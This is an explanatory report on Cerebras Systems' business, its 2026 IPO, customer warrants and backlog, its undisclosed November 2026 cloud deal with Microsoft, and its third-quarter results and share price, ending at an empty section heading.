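# Cerebras's November 2026 cloud deal with Microsoft

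## What is Cerebras, and what does it sell?

Cerebras Systems is an American company that makes computer chips for artificial intelligence. On 12 November 2026 it announced third-quarter revenue that beat analysts' forecasts on the company's own adjusted measure. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that the company also named Microsoft as a new customer that day, after earlier deals with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. Wheatley reported that the shares rose almost 18% on the news in late trading that day, while Basis Report's *Cerebras Systems Surges 17% on Microsoft Deal* put the gain at 17%.

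Cerebras is a company in Sunnyvale, California, that designs an unusually large chip, builds a computer around it, and either sells the computer or rents out the use of it. It has no chip factory, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its chips. Cerebras is much smaller than hyperscalers such as AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, which run very large data centers and rent the computing out to others.

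### Inference and the wafer-scale chip

Developers train an AI model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks it for an answer. Cerebras's machines can do both training and inference, but the company now markets itself mainly on the speed of its inference.

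Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. They usually write one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so long answers take a while. Engineers measure the speed of an inference service in tokens per second. Cerebras (2026) reports in its first-quarter results that Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI runs on Cerebras hardware, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. That is roughly a page of text or more every second. Cerebras is betting that customers will value this speed whenever a person is waiting for a response, such as a programmer using a coding assistant or a caller talking to an automated voice. Newer "reasoning" models lengthen the wait because they work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

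Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on screens. Their ability to do many calculations at once also suits AI. Nvidia is the leading supplier, and Cerebras compares its products with Nvidia's.

Cerebras makes wafer-scale chips. Each is a single processor, about the size of a dinner plate, made from nearly all of a wafer, the thin disc of silicon on which chipmakers print circuits. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens of separate chips. Every wafer has flaws, and cutting it up means that a flaw spoils only the small chip it falls on. To use the wafer in one piece, Cerebras developed a way to connect the regions that other manufacturers would cut apart, and it built in spare parts so that the chip can shut down a flawed area and route around it. Cerebras does this for speed, because data moves much faster within one chip than between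 chips.

The current chip, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimeters and holds 4 trillion transistors. It is about 29 times larger than Nvidia's B200, which is sold as a package of two pieces of silicon totaling about 1,600 square millimeters. In the prospectus for its May 2026 stock market listing, Cerebras described the WSE-3 as 58 times larger than the B200, but that figure counts only one of the two pieces. Each WSE-3 sits inside a computer called the CS-3, which supplies its power and cooling, and customers can link many CS-3s into a single system.

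### Three ways of earning money

Cerebras's older business is selling computers outright. Buyers install the machines in their own data centers, which suits governments, laboratories and companies that want full control over their data. Orders from one customer, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, were the main reason hardware revenue grew in 2025. Cerebras generally records the revenue when it ships or delivers a system, or when the customer formally accepts it, so one large order can raise revenue in one quarter and make the next look weak.

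Cerebras also keeps some of its machines in leased data centers and rents out access to them. Small customers of this cloud can pay by the token, while large ones can reserve a fixed amount of capacity for years under a take-or-pay contract, meaning they pay whether or not they use it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has such a contract, which Cerebras values at more than $20 billion. Cerebras receives revenue from reserved capacity steadily over the life of the contract but has to fund the equipment beforehand. Its spending on property and equipment rose from $23.4 million in 2024 to $382.7 million in 2025, mostly for systems to serve its cloud.

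Finally, Cerebras sells through other companies' clouds. Some partners list its inference service in their online marketplaces, where their customers can buy it alongside other software. Microsoft was already doing this before the November deal. In its prospectus, Cerebras listed Microsoft Marketplace among its sales channels, along with the marketplaces of AWS, IBM and several smaller firms. AWS had gone further by then. It had signed a binding term sheet, a short contract that sets the main points of a deal, to become the first hyperscaler to install Cerebras machines in its own data centers. Such deals appeal to Cerebras because a hyperscaler already sells computing to a great many businesses.

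Cerebras's accounts divide revenue into two lines, "hardware" and "cloud and other services", which do not match these three routes. The second line includes sales through both Cerebras's own cloud and partner clouds, along with software subscriptions, technical support, custom work on AI models, and fees for running machines that customers own. Part of that line's growth in 2025 came from servicing the larger number of computers Cerebras had sold in Abu Dhabi, so the line only loosely measures how much computing the company rents out. If a hyperscaler bought machines outright, the sale would presumably count as hardware, even if the buyer meant to rent them out as a cloud service.

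Subject to that caution, the balance between the two lines has changed quickly. The table shows revenue under standard US accounting rules. The annual figures come from the prospectus, those for early 2026 from the company's June release, and those for the latest quarter from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

| Period | Hardware ($ million) | Cloud and other services ($ million) | Cloud and other services, share of total |
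|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 212.0 | 78.3 | 27% |
| 2025 | 358.4 | 151.6 | 30% |
| January–March 2026 | 110.6 | 82.8 | 43% |
| July–September 2026 | 68.9 | 141.9 | 67% |

In 2025 Cerebras still mainly sold computers. By the autumn of 2026 two-thirds of its revenue came from services, and hardware sales were lower than in the same quarter a year earlier. The company had told investors in its prospectus to expect this shift as it began delivering capacity to OpenAI. Analysts expected it too. In the forecasts that S&P Global (2026) summarized in June, cloud and services revenue more than tripled in 2026 and drove most of the growth after that. Total revenue was forecast to reach $19.7 billion by 2030, nearly 39 times the 2025 figure, which suggests how much success investors had already assumed.

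### From founding to the stock market

Cerebras's five founders say they decided in 2015 that AI would need a new kind of computer rather than adapted versions of existing chips. They incorporated the company in Delaware in April 2016. One of them, Andrew Feldman, is chief executive.

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, but found few buyers. In their letter to investors, the founders recall some early customers in supercomputing and the life sciences, but say the wider market "wasn't ready". Revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025, as the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for AI computing. The founders attribute most of the later growth to demand for fast inference. The 2025 accounts only partly support this, since 70% of that year's revenue came from hardware, which customers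 can also use for training.

Cerebras's operations lost $145.9 million in 2025. The company reported net income of $237.8 million for the year, but that included a one-time accounting gain of $363.3 million connected with an earlier agreement to sell shares.

Cerebras reached the stock market on its second attempt. It first filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, in September 2024, but withdrew the filing in October 2025 without having set a price or a number of shares, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* links the withdrawal to scrutiny from regulators and to worries about reliance on G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that accounted for 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024.

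Cerebras (2026) announced a new IPO filing on 17 April 2026, by which time it had the OpenAI contract. Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches IPOs, estimated that the sale could raise up to $2.0 billion. The final prospectus, dated 13 May, offered 30 million shares at $185 each, or $5.55 billion, and gave the banks handling the sale an option on another 4.5 million. Trading on the Nasdaq began on 14 May. In June Cerebras reported gross proceeds of $6.4 billion, more than three times Renaissance Capital's figure. That amount matches the total for all 34.5 million shares, so the banks evidently used their option in full. The company called the sale the largest IPO by any semiconductor business.

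The new shareholders got very little say in how Cerebras spends the money. Each share sold in the offering carries one vote, while the founders, employees and earlier investors held shares with 20 votes each. Those shares had about 99.2% of the voting power at the time of the listing.

### Backlog and warrants

Contracted backlog is revenue from signed contracts that a company has not yet recorded. Companies report it in their filings as "remaining performance obligations". If a customer agrees to pay Cerebras $10 million a year for three years of reserved capacity, the backlog grows by $30 million on signing, then shrinks as Cerebras provides the service and records the revenue. Customers who pay by the token without committing in advance don't add to the backlog, however much they use.

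Cerebras's backlog was $26 billion at the end of September 2026, up from the $25 billion it had reported in August, according to Wheatley. The September figure is about 51 times the company's 2025 revenue. The backlog is good evidence of demand, at least from the customers who signed the contracts, and Feldman told analysts that a significant portion of it comes from OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence of future revenue, because Cerebras earns the money only by building and running the capacity it has promised. The $1 billion increase is new contracts minus work delivered, so it doesn't show how much new business Cerebras signed.

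A customer warrant is a right that Cerebras gives a customer to buy its shares at a set price. When that price is close to zero, Cerebras is in effect giving the customer shares in return for its business. OpenAI's warrant covers up to 33.4 million shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. At the listing price of $185, they would be worth about $6.2 billion. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages, as it meets commercial targets and as Cerebras's market value rises. It gets the full number only if it buys 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, well over twice the 750 megawatts it has firmly committed to. (The industry measures large computing deals by the electric power the machines draw.) G42 also received warrants, at one cent a share, and exercised them in January and April 2026.

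Accountants treat such a warrant as a discount to the customer. If a customer pays $100 and $15 of the warrant's value is assigned to that purchase, Cerebras receives $100 in cash but reports $85 of revenue. Filings call the $15 "contra-revenue", and the company makes these deductions as the customer's purchases come through. They began in the first quarter of 2026 at $2.1 million and had grown to $36.4 million by the third, according to 24/7 Wall St. At the end of March, Cerebras still had about $516 million of warrant value on its balance sheet to deduct.

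Cerebras leaves the deductions out of its preferred measure of revenue, arguing that no cash changes hands and that they don't reflect prices or sales volumes. That is reasonable as far as cash goes, but every share that a customer buys for next to nothing under the warrants leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The warrants also make a large order harder to interpret, because they give the customer a reason to buy that is unrelated to the speed of the chips.

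## What did Cerebras and Microsoft agree?

The public knows very little about the agreement, and all of it comes from Cerebras. In its earnings release of 12 November, the company mentioned only a cloud deal with a "top three hyperscaler". According to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026), chief executive Andrew Feldman confirmed on that day's earnings call that the deal was with Microsoft, but the financial terms remained undisclosed.

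### What is on record

Feldman told the broadcaster CNBC that the companies signed in October, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026), and that he expected the first revenue between January and March 2027. Wheatley quotes him as saying, "We believe revenue begins to show up in quarter one of fiscal 2027." Neither company has published a contractual start date. Cerebras promised further details for 2027, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026).

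On the day it announced the deal, Cerebras raised its 2026 revenue forecast from $880–890 million to $940–960 million. If Microsoft's payments only start to count as revenue in 2027, they cannot be the reason for the increase.

Neither company has disclosed the price, amount of computing, contract length or data centers involved. It is also unclear whether Microsoft has committed to a minimum purchase or has only agreed terms on which it may buy. Cerebras hasn't said which machines Microsoft will use. It plans to move from its current CS-3 computer to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026), a Russian trade report based on coverage by DataCenter Dynamics. Feldman expects the first revenue from Microsoft in the same quarter, so Microsoft could use either model.

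Another open question is whether Microsoft received a warrant. OpenAI and G42 both did, so one for Microsoft would not be surprising.

Microsoft appears to have made no public statement about the agreement, and neither company seems to have added any details between 13 November and early December. There is little doubt that a contract exists, because Feldman named the customer to investors and a false claim would expose Cerebras to lawsuits. But Microsoft has been more open about its dealings with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. In July the two companies jointly announced that Microsoft would install AMD's Helios systems in Azure, its cloud service. Harris (2026), in *AMD Expands Microsoft Foothold With New Azure AI Deal*, reported that they said the systems would run advanced AI models for Microsoft and its customers. AMD also said the systems would ship in the second half of 2026.

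Microsoft may be silent about Cerebras because the commitment is small, or because Microsoft is waiting to launch a product, which would fit Cerebras's promise of details next year. Nothing published so far favors either explanation.

### Three forms a "cloud deal" could take

People in the industry use "cloud deal" for several kinds of contract. Microsoft might rent capacity in data centers that Cerebras runs, buy Cerebras machines for its own data centers, or resell Cerebras's inference service to Azure customers. The type of contract determines which company has to fund the data centers and when Cerebras can report the revenue.

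| Form | Who pays for the building | How Cerebras would record the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Rental of capacity that Cerebras hosts | Cerebras, usually through a lease, unless the contract passes the cost on | As cloud revenue, steadily over the contract |
| Purchase of machines | Microsoft | As hardware revenue, on shipment, delivery or acceptance |
| Resale to Azure customers | Whichever company houses the machines | As cloud revenue, usually as customers use the service |

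Under its contract, OpenAI rents computing from Cerebras. When the companies announced the deal in January, they said that Cerebras would host the computing and build it in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Cerebras can host its machines in space leased from a data center developer instead of constructing its own building.

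Oladimeji (2026), in *Cerebras Secures 40MW at Digi Power X Alabama Facility*, reported that in one such lease Cerebras had agreed to take 40 megawatts at a site in Columbiana, Alabama, for an initial ten years and $1.1 billion. That averages $110 million a year, or $2.75 million per megawatt per year. The developer, Digi Power X, was still building the site and planned to deliver 15 megawatts first and the other 25 later.

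If Cerebras took on a lease like that for Microsoft, its risk would depend heavily on how long Microsoft committed to stay. With a ten-year lease and a three-year customer contract, Cerebras would have to find another tenant for the remaining seven years. A contract can shift part of this burden to the customer. Cerebras pays some data center costs on behalf of customers and bills them back. It counts these reimbursements as revenue under standard accounting rules, but excludes them as "pass-through revenue" from core revenue, its own adjusted measure.

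Renting out capacity also becomes less profitable when Cerebras runs short of it. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Cerebras was temporarily leasing back data center capacity it had deployed with an existing client. Chief financial officer Bob Komin expected this to lower gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) in the cloud and services business by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026. If Cerebras had to lease back capacity to serve Microsoft, the deal would add much less to profit than to revenue.

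A purchase would spare Cerebras those costs. Oracle's deal seems to work this way, at least in where the machines are located. Feldman said that they would go into Oracle's own data centers and that Oracle's inference service should open in the summer of 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *“英伟达劲敌”盘后大涨17%！Cerebras业绩大幅超预期 拿下微软订单* (2026). Under a similar contract, Microsoft would provide the building, power and cooling, and Cerebras would not have to fund equipment that takes several years to pay for itself. But a sale brings in revenue only once, so Cerebras would need Microsoft to order again to keep that revenue up.

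Cerebras could also earn revenue from a purchase well before any Azure customer used the machines, so Feldman's forecast of revenue in early 2027 doesn't imply that Microsoft will have a service running by then.

Resale would go further than Microsoft's existing role of listing Cerebras in its online marketplace. The closest parallel is AWS's plan to offer Cerebras inference through Bedrock, its service for using AI models from many developers. Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026) put the Bedrock launch in the first quarter of 2027. A similar arrangement with Microsoft would let businesses choose Cerebras's faster service inside Azure and pay for it on their ordinary Microsoft bill.

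The accounting for resale depends on which company counts as the seller. Suppose an Azure customer pays $100 and Microsoft keeps $20. Cerebras keeps $80 either way, but it reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost if it is the seller, and only $80 of revenue if Microsoft is.

These forms can overlap. Microsoft could rent capacity from Cerebras and resell it through Azure, or buy machines and sell access to them. It could also use the computing only for its own products.

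The deal is most likely a rental, judging by how Cerebras uses the word "cloud". Reuters notes that the company's accounts put the OpenAI contract under cloud and services. ServerNews discusses the Oracle agreement under hardware, reporting that third-quarter hardware revenue did not yet include it. If Cerebras used the same categories when it announced a "cloud deal" with Microsoft, then Microsoft is paying for computing as a service, whether for itself or for its customers.

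The case for a rental is far from conclusive. "Cloud deal" can mean a deal with a cloud company, and the news outlets that repeated the phrase all drew on the same announcement, so their repetition adds no evidence. The shortage of data center space also counts against a rental. Reuters reported that on the earnings call Feldman blamed delays in supplying OpenAI on an industry-wide lack of land and power. A new rental customer would add to the demand for scarce space, while a buyer with its own buildings would ease the problem. The timing doesn't show which form the deal took, since any of them could bring in some revenue by March 2027.

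### Does the small rise in backlog mean a small deal?

Some press coverage has tried to judge the deal's size from Cerebras's contracted backlog, which rose from $25 billion to $26 billion. Wheatley wrote that this small increase did little to settle concerns that the agreements with AWS, Oracle and Microsoft are all fairly small. The reasoning is that three large signed contracts should have produced a large jump.

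Cerebras's backlog rose by about $0.7 billion, less than the difference between the rounded figures. Cerebras (2026) reported a backlog of $25.4 billion in its August results, and International Business Times gives the new figure as $26.1 billion. Cerebras also recorded about $0.2 billion of revenue during the quarter, some of which will have come out of the backlog. Unless customers canceled or reduced earlier orders, new commitments were therefore between about $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion.

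For Microsoft, however, the argument fails because the backlog figure is for 30 September and Feldman says the companies signed in October. Cerebras could not have counted the contract yet, so the figure doesn't indicate how much Microsoft agreed to spend. ServerNews also reports that the $26.1 billion excludes the Microsoft and Oracle deals. That report is second-hand, and it matters more for Oracle, which announced its agreement in October but may have signed it earlier.

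Growth in OpenAI's business may explain part of the increase. ServerNews reports that Cerebras expanded its agreement with OpenAI in the third quarter but doesn't give an amount.

Wheatley's argument is stronger against the AWS deal. AWS signed its binding term sheet before Cerebras listed its shares in May, so a large firm commitment from AWS could have appeared in the September backlog. The inference is still uncertain, because AWS may pay according to use, which would add nothing to the backlog.

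Cerebras's backlog for 31 December will be the first that can include the Microsoft deal. A rental with guaranteed payments would add the full value of those payments, and a purchase would add the value of any machines ordered but not yet delivered. A resale agreement with no minimum commitment would add nothing. Oracle's contract could enter the backlog at the same time, so outsiders may not be able to tell how much of any increase came from Microsoft unless Cerebras reports the two separately.

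Cerebras's forecast for 2027 is a slightly better clue, though a weak one. When the company announced the deal, it repeated its existing forecast that revenue would triple in 2027, which EconoTimes calculates would be roughly $2.85 billion. If Microsoft had added a lot of unexpected business for that year, Cerebras might have been expected to raise the forecast. But it may have already counted on the contract when it first made the forecast, or it may lack the data center space to serve more customers in 2027. The forecast also covers only one year, and a contract that starts small in 2027 could grow considerably after that.

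## What did the third-quarter results show?

For July to September 2026, Cerebras reported revenue of $210.8 million and a net loss of $161.2 million, or 67 cents a share, under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. On its own "core" measures, it had revenue of $230.9 million and a profit of $29.8 million, or 12 cents a share. The results differ mainly because the core measures exclude the cost of shares that Cerebras gives to customers and staff.

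### From GAAP revenue to core revenue

Cerebras calculates core revenue by first subtracting $16.4 million of pass-through revenue, the data center costs it bills back to customers, from GAAP revenue. It adds back $36.4 million of warrant amortization, the quarter's deductions for customer warrants. Allowing for rounding, core revenue was $230.9 million.

Removing pass-through revenue makes it easier to see how much computing Cerebras is selling. The company earns almost nothing on pass-through costs. It reported in August that it billed customers $14.5 million for $14.1 million of these costs in the second quarter. Including these sums would make sales look larger and gross margin lower. The amounts are still modest, but they have grown from $4.1 million in the first quarter.

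Adding back the warrants is more debatable, because they are part of the price. In the second quarter, Cerebras counted $82.1 million of hardware sales as core revenue, before deducting $28.0 million for warrants. For every $100 of hardware it sold, it gave customers warrants valued at about $34 in its accounts. That fell to about $20 in the third quarter. In the cloud business, the figure was about $13 in both quarters.

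The gap between the two measures is likely to last for years. At the end of June, Cerebras still had $1.13 billion of warrant value on its balance sheet to deduct, more than twice the March figure. It classed $168 million of that as current, which normally means a company expects to deduct it within 12 months. That would average about $42 million a quarter.

The table compares the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025, when there were no warrants or pass-through revenue to adjust for. The GAAP figures come from 24/7 Wall St.

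| | Q3 2025 ($ million) | Q3 2026, GAAP ($ million) | Change | Q3 2026, core ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 96.8 | 68.9 | −29% | 86.0 | −11% |
| Cloud and other services | 38.9 | 141.9 | +265% | 144.9 | +272% |
| Total | 135.7 | 210.8 | +55% | 230.9 | +70% |

Cloud revenue nearly quadrupled from a year earlier, both before and after warrant deductions. GAAP hardware revenue fell by $28 million, but warrant deductions accounted for about $17 million of that decline. Before those deductions, hardware revenue fell only 11%.

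Reports disagreed about whether revenue beat expectations because they compared different revenue figures with the same forecast. 24/7 Wall St. compared GAAP revenue of $210.8 million with the analysts' average forecast of $214.7 million and called it a narrow miss. Wheatley compared core revenue with the same average and found a clear beat. Wheatley's comparison is the right one, because the analysts were almost certainly forecasting core revenue. Their average falls within the range of $214–216 million that Cerebras gave investors for core revenue in August.

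Cerebras beat third-quarter revenue forecasts because of hardware. According to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a news flash from a Chinese financial outlet, analysts had expected core hardware revenue of $64.6 million, and Cerebras reported $86 million. Subtracting the hardware forecast from the total revenue forecast leaves about $150 million for cloud, slightly more than the $144.9 million Cerebras reported. Average forecasts like these can come from different groups of analysts, so the small shortfall in cloud may not be real, but the $21 million surprise in hardware is too large to explain that way.

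### Gross margin

Yicai reports a gross margin of 20% for the quarter, which it describes as far below the 35.7% that analysts expected. This comparison probably also mixes two accounting bases. Yicai doesn't say which basis it used, but 20% fits the GAAP accounts, where the margin was 14% in the second quarter. The analysts were more likely forecasting something close to the core margin, which Cerebras had said would be 38–40%.

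Cerebras's core margin for the third quarter was probably in the high thirties. Adding back the warrant deductions and removing pass-through revenue and the costs it covers would raise the 20% margin to about 34%. Cerebras also excludes stock compensation for staff whose pay counts as a direct cost, such as those who build and run the machines. That would add a few more points, depending on how much of the compensation went to those staff. On this estimate, Cerebras either met its forecast or fell slightly short of it.

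| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | high thirties (estimate) |

The core margin has therefore declined during 2026 as sales have grown. Most of the fall between the first and second quarters came from the cloud business, where the core margin dropped from about 53% to 42%. Komin had warned in June that leasing back capacity would cause a drop of about that size. If the leasing is as temporary as Cerebras says, some of the lost margin should return in 2027.

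Depreciation will have the opposite effect. A company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it, and each year's share is called depreciation. Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but recorded only $43 million of depreciation and amortization. Much of the cost of those machines will therefore appear in later quarters, and the core measures don't exclude it.

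Hardware looks much less profitable when the warrants are counted as a discount. In the second quarter, the core gross margin on hardware was 39%, but the GAAP margin was under 2%, with a gross profit of about $1 million on $54.1 million of revenue. For shareholders, the GAAP margin is more accurate in that quarter, because existing shareholders paid for the discount through dilution.

### How one quarter produced both a loss and a profit

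Two items account for nearly all of the $191 million between the GAAP loss and the core profit.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| GAAP net loss | −161.2 |
| Add back stock compensation | +155.1 |
| Add back warrant amortization | +36.4 |
| Other adjustments, net | about −0.5 |
| Core profit | 29.8 |

The loss of 67 cents a share includes stock compensation, which is pay that employees receive in shares. This is by far the largest item, at about 64 cents a share. Some reports wrongly said the loss excluded it. Wheatley describes the 67 cents as a loss "before certain costs such as stock compensation", but does warn that the figure is not directly comparable with the 14-cent loss that analysts had forecast. 24/7 Wall St. correctly labels it a GAAP loss but still compares it with the 14 cents, and so reports a miss of 372%.

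The analysts' forecast of a 14-cent loss per share was almost certainly a non-GAAP figure. Cerebras had recorded $377 million of stock compensation in the previous quarter, so a GAAP forecast would have shown a much larger loss. The fairer comparison is with the core profit of 12 cents a share, which beat the forecast by 26 cents.

Cerebras's core operating margin was −14%, Wheatley reports, which means that its business of selling computers and computing lost about $32 million even after all the adjustments. The core profit of $29.8 million therefore required about $62 million from outside that business.

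The GAAP figures give nearly the same amount. A 20% gross margin gives a gross profit of about $42 million. Yicai reports operating expenses of $266.2 million, so the operating loss was about $224 million. The net loss was $161.2 million, which leaves about $63 million of income from outside operations.

Most of this was probably interest on the money Cerebras raised in its stock market listing. The company had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and $63 million in a quarter would be an annual return of about 3%. Similar income was $27 million in the second quarter, when Cerebras held the proceeds for only about half the period. The interest will shrink as Cerebras spends the cash on data centers and machines, so the operating loss is a better guide to how the business is doing.

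Even that loss was smaller than Cerebras had predicted. In August it forecast a core operating margin between −25% and −23%. Higher sales explain part of the difference, but lower spending seems to have mattered more. The August forecasts implied about $135 million in core operating expenses, which are mainly research, sales and administration. Cerebras actually spent around $120 million, roughly the same as in the second quarter. It may have become more efficient, or it may have hired more slowly than planned and delayed some of the cost until later quarters.

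Investors have long argued over whether to count stock compensation as an expense. Companies that exclude it point out that no cash leaves the business and that the accounting charge depends on what the shares were worth when employees received them. Critics reply that employees accept shares in place of wages. If Cerebras stopped granting shares, it would have to pay employees more in cash or lose them.

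Cerebras's stock compensation was about $10 million in the first quarter, $377 million in the second and $155.1 million in the third. The second-quarter jump probably reflects awards that employees could collect only once the company had listed its shares, so it would be unfair to treat it as a normal running cost. The third-quarter charge may include some of these awards too, but the listing was over by then and the charge still equaled 74% of GAAP revenue. If just half of that charge were a lasting cost, including it would turn the core profit of $29.8 million into a loss of about $48 million.

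Share awards can also use up cash. In the first half of 2026 Cerebras paid $417 million for taxes withheld in connection with the listing and an earlier tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their shares. Companies commonly handle such taxes by keeping some of an employee's shares and paying the tax in cash. If Cerebras did this, it was spending cash to limit the number of new shares.

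### The fourth quarter depends on hardware

Cerebras forecast core revenue of $310–330 million for October to December. Analysts had expected $271.2 million, according to Yicai. Cerebras expects cloud revenue to stay roughly flat, apparently because new data center space is arriving late. If cloud revenue is again about $145 million, hardware has to bring in $165–185 million, about twice as much as in the third quarter.

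| Core revenue ($ million) | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 111.6 | 82.1 | 86.0 | about 175 (implied) |
| Cloud and other services | 79.8 | 127.7 | 144.9 | about 145 |
| Total | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 | 310–330 |

Cerebras's revenue shifted from one-time hardware sales toward recurring cloud contracts in the second and third quarters, which 24/7 Wall St. described as the structural change that management has been engineering. The fourth-quarter forecast reverses this shift. Hardware would rise from 37% of core revenue to about 55%, close to its share at the start of the year. For 2026 as a whole, the two businesses would be nearly the same size.

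Cerebras does not appear to have said who is buying the extra machines. Feldman gave analysts a general explanation, which Wheatley quotes: "long lead times in GPUs and more expense creates opportunity for us". He means that some buyers are turning to Cerebras because Nvidia's chips are expensive and take a long time to arrive. He may be right, but he doesn't name a customer or an order in that remark.

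Oracle is the most obvious candidate, because it reportedly contributed nothing to third-quarter hardware revenue and needs machines well before its service opens next summer. AWS will need machines sooner, for its Bedrock launch, but it may not be buying them outright. The buyers in the United Arab Emirates could also have placed another large order, as they have in the past. Microsoft is unlikely to account for any of it, because Feldman expects no revenue from that deal until 2027.

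If most of the fourth-quarter hardware goes to a customer that holds the warrants, GAAP revenue could again be well below core revenue. The same $175 million would be worth considerably more to shareholders if it came from a new customer paying the full price in cash.

Hardware revenue also depends on when the machines reach the customer, so a delay of a few weeks can easily make it fall short of forecasts. If a third of the expected machines arrived in January instead of December, core revenue for 2026 would fall by about $58 million, to roughly $895 million, even if no customer canceled an order.

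Cerebras has raised its 2026 forecast twice. It expected core revenue of $855–865 million in June, $880–890 million in August, and $940–960 million in November. The midpoint of the latest range is about 86% above 2025's revenue. About a quarter of the November increase came from better-than-expected third-quarter sales, and the rest from a higher fourth-quarter forecast. Cerebras expects cloud revenue to be flat in that quarter, so it is relying on hardware for nearly all of the growth.

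### Tripling revenue in 2027

Cerebras expects revenue to triple in 2027, to about $2.85 billion. That is slightly below the $2.92 billion analysts had forecast on average.

Cerebras had made the forecast by 12 August at the latest, when Komin said in the second-quarter release that the company planned to "more than triple revenue in 2027". In a transcript of that day's call posted on Webull, an investment platform, the forecast is for revenue to more than double. The transcript's wording suggests it was machine-translated, so the company's release is more reliable.

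Cerebras therefore made the forecast about two months before it signed the contract with Microsoft, although the two companies may already have been negotiating. The multiple has barely changed since then. In August, tripling the expected 2026 revenue would have given about $2.66 billion. The same multiple now gives almost $200 million more, because Cerebras expects higher revenue in 2026. It is hard to tell whether Cerebras meant to raise the forecast, because "triple" is a round number and the company has dropped the words "more than".

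To reach $2.85 billion, Cerebras would have to average about $710 million a quarter, more than twice its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. At a steady growth rate, revenue would have to rise about 35% each quarter and would pass $1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2027. Core revenue grew by 10% in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 implies growth of 39%, but that depends on a jump in hardware sales that Cerebras would then have to sustain.

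Most of the increase would have to come from the cloud business. If Cerebras kept selling $175 million of hardware in every quarter of 2027, well above its 2026 average, hardware would bring in $700 million for the year. Cloud revenue would have to provide the other $2.15 billion, more than four times its likely total for 2026.

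## Why did the shares jump 17%?

Cerebras's shares rose about 17% on Friday 13 November, the day after the results, but had lost that gain by the end of the month. Investors had learned several things at once, so the price alone can't show which mattered most. The other evidence is thin, but it suggests that Cerebras's improving profit margins mattered more than the Microsoft deal.

### The price before and after

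The shares closed at $97.75 on Thursday 12 November, 47% below the $185 at which Cerebras had sold them in May. Cerebras then released its results. Within 12 minutes of the end of regular trading, the shares were up 12%, according to *Cerebras Systems盘后上涨12%* (2026), a news flash from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. The gain reached almost 18% that evening. International Business Times reported a price of $115.06 shortly before the market opened on Friday, and Reuters put the rise at about 17% during the day's trading.

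The 17% in the headlines is therefore the rise partway through the day, and the shares probably closed with a smaller gain. *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*, a page on the stock analysis site InTickers, gives a price of $108.72 for Sunday 15 November. Markets don't trade on Sundays, so this is presumably Friday's closing price, which would make the day's gain 11%. That figure is uncertain because InTickers is a minor source and may have used some other price.

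The shares closed at $94.24 on 27 November, below their level before the results. On 1 December NVIDIA (2026) announced a multiyear partnership with Cerebras, and the shares closed up 17.29%, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026). That took them to about $117, slightly above their level on the morning of 13 November, but this second rise had a different cause from the first.

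The table shows the share price since the listing. The May and June prices come from *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (Wheatley, 2026), the September close from *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock Price Up 6.4%* (Byerly, 2026), the October price from *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock Jumps 1.7%* (Kearing, 2026), and the late November closes from *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

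| Date (2026) | Share price | Compared with the $185 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, first trade | $350.00 | +89% |
| 14 May, close | $311.07 | +68% |
| 23 June, after first-quarter results | about $202 | +9% |
| 12 August, before second-quarter results | about $261 | +41% |
| 17 August | about $256 | +38% |
| 28 September | $196.74 | +6% |
| 23 October | $110.82 | −40% |
| 6 November | about $90 | −51% |
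| 12 November, before third-quarter results | $97.75 | −47% |
| 13 November, probable close | $108.72 | −41% |
| 27 November | $94.24 | −49% |
| 30 November | $99.56 | −46% |
| 1 December | about $117 | −37% |

The shares' largest fall, 44% from 28 September to 23 October, came between quarterly reports. At $115 after the November jump, the shares had regained only about $17 of the $99 they had lost since 28 September.

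### Several pieces of news at once
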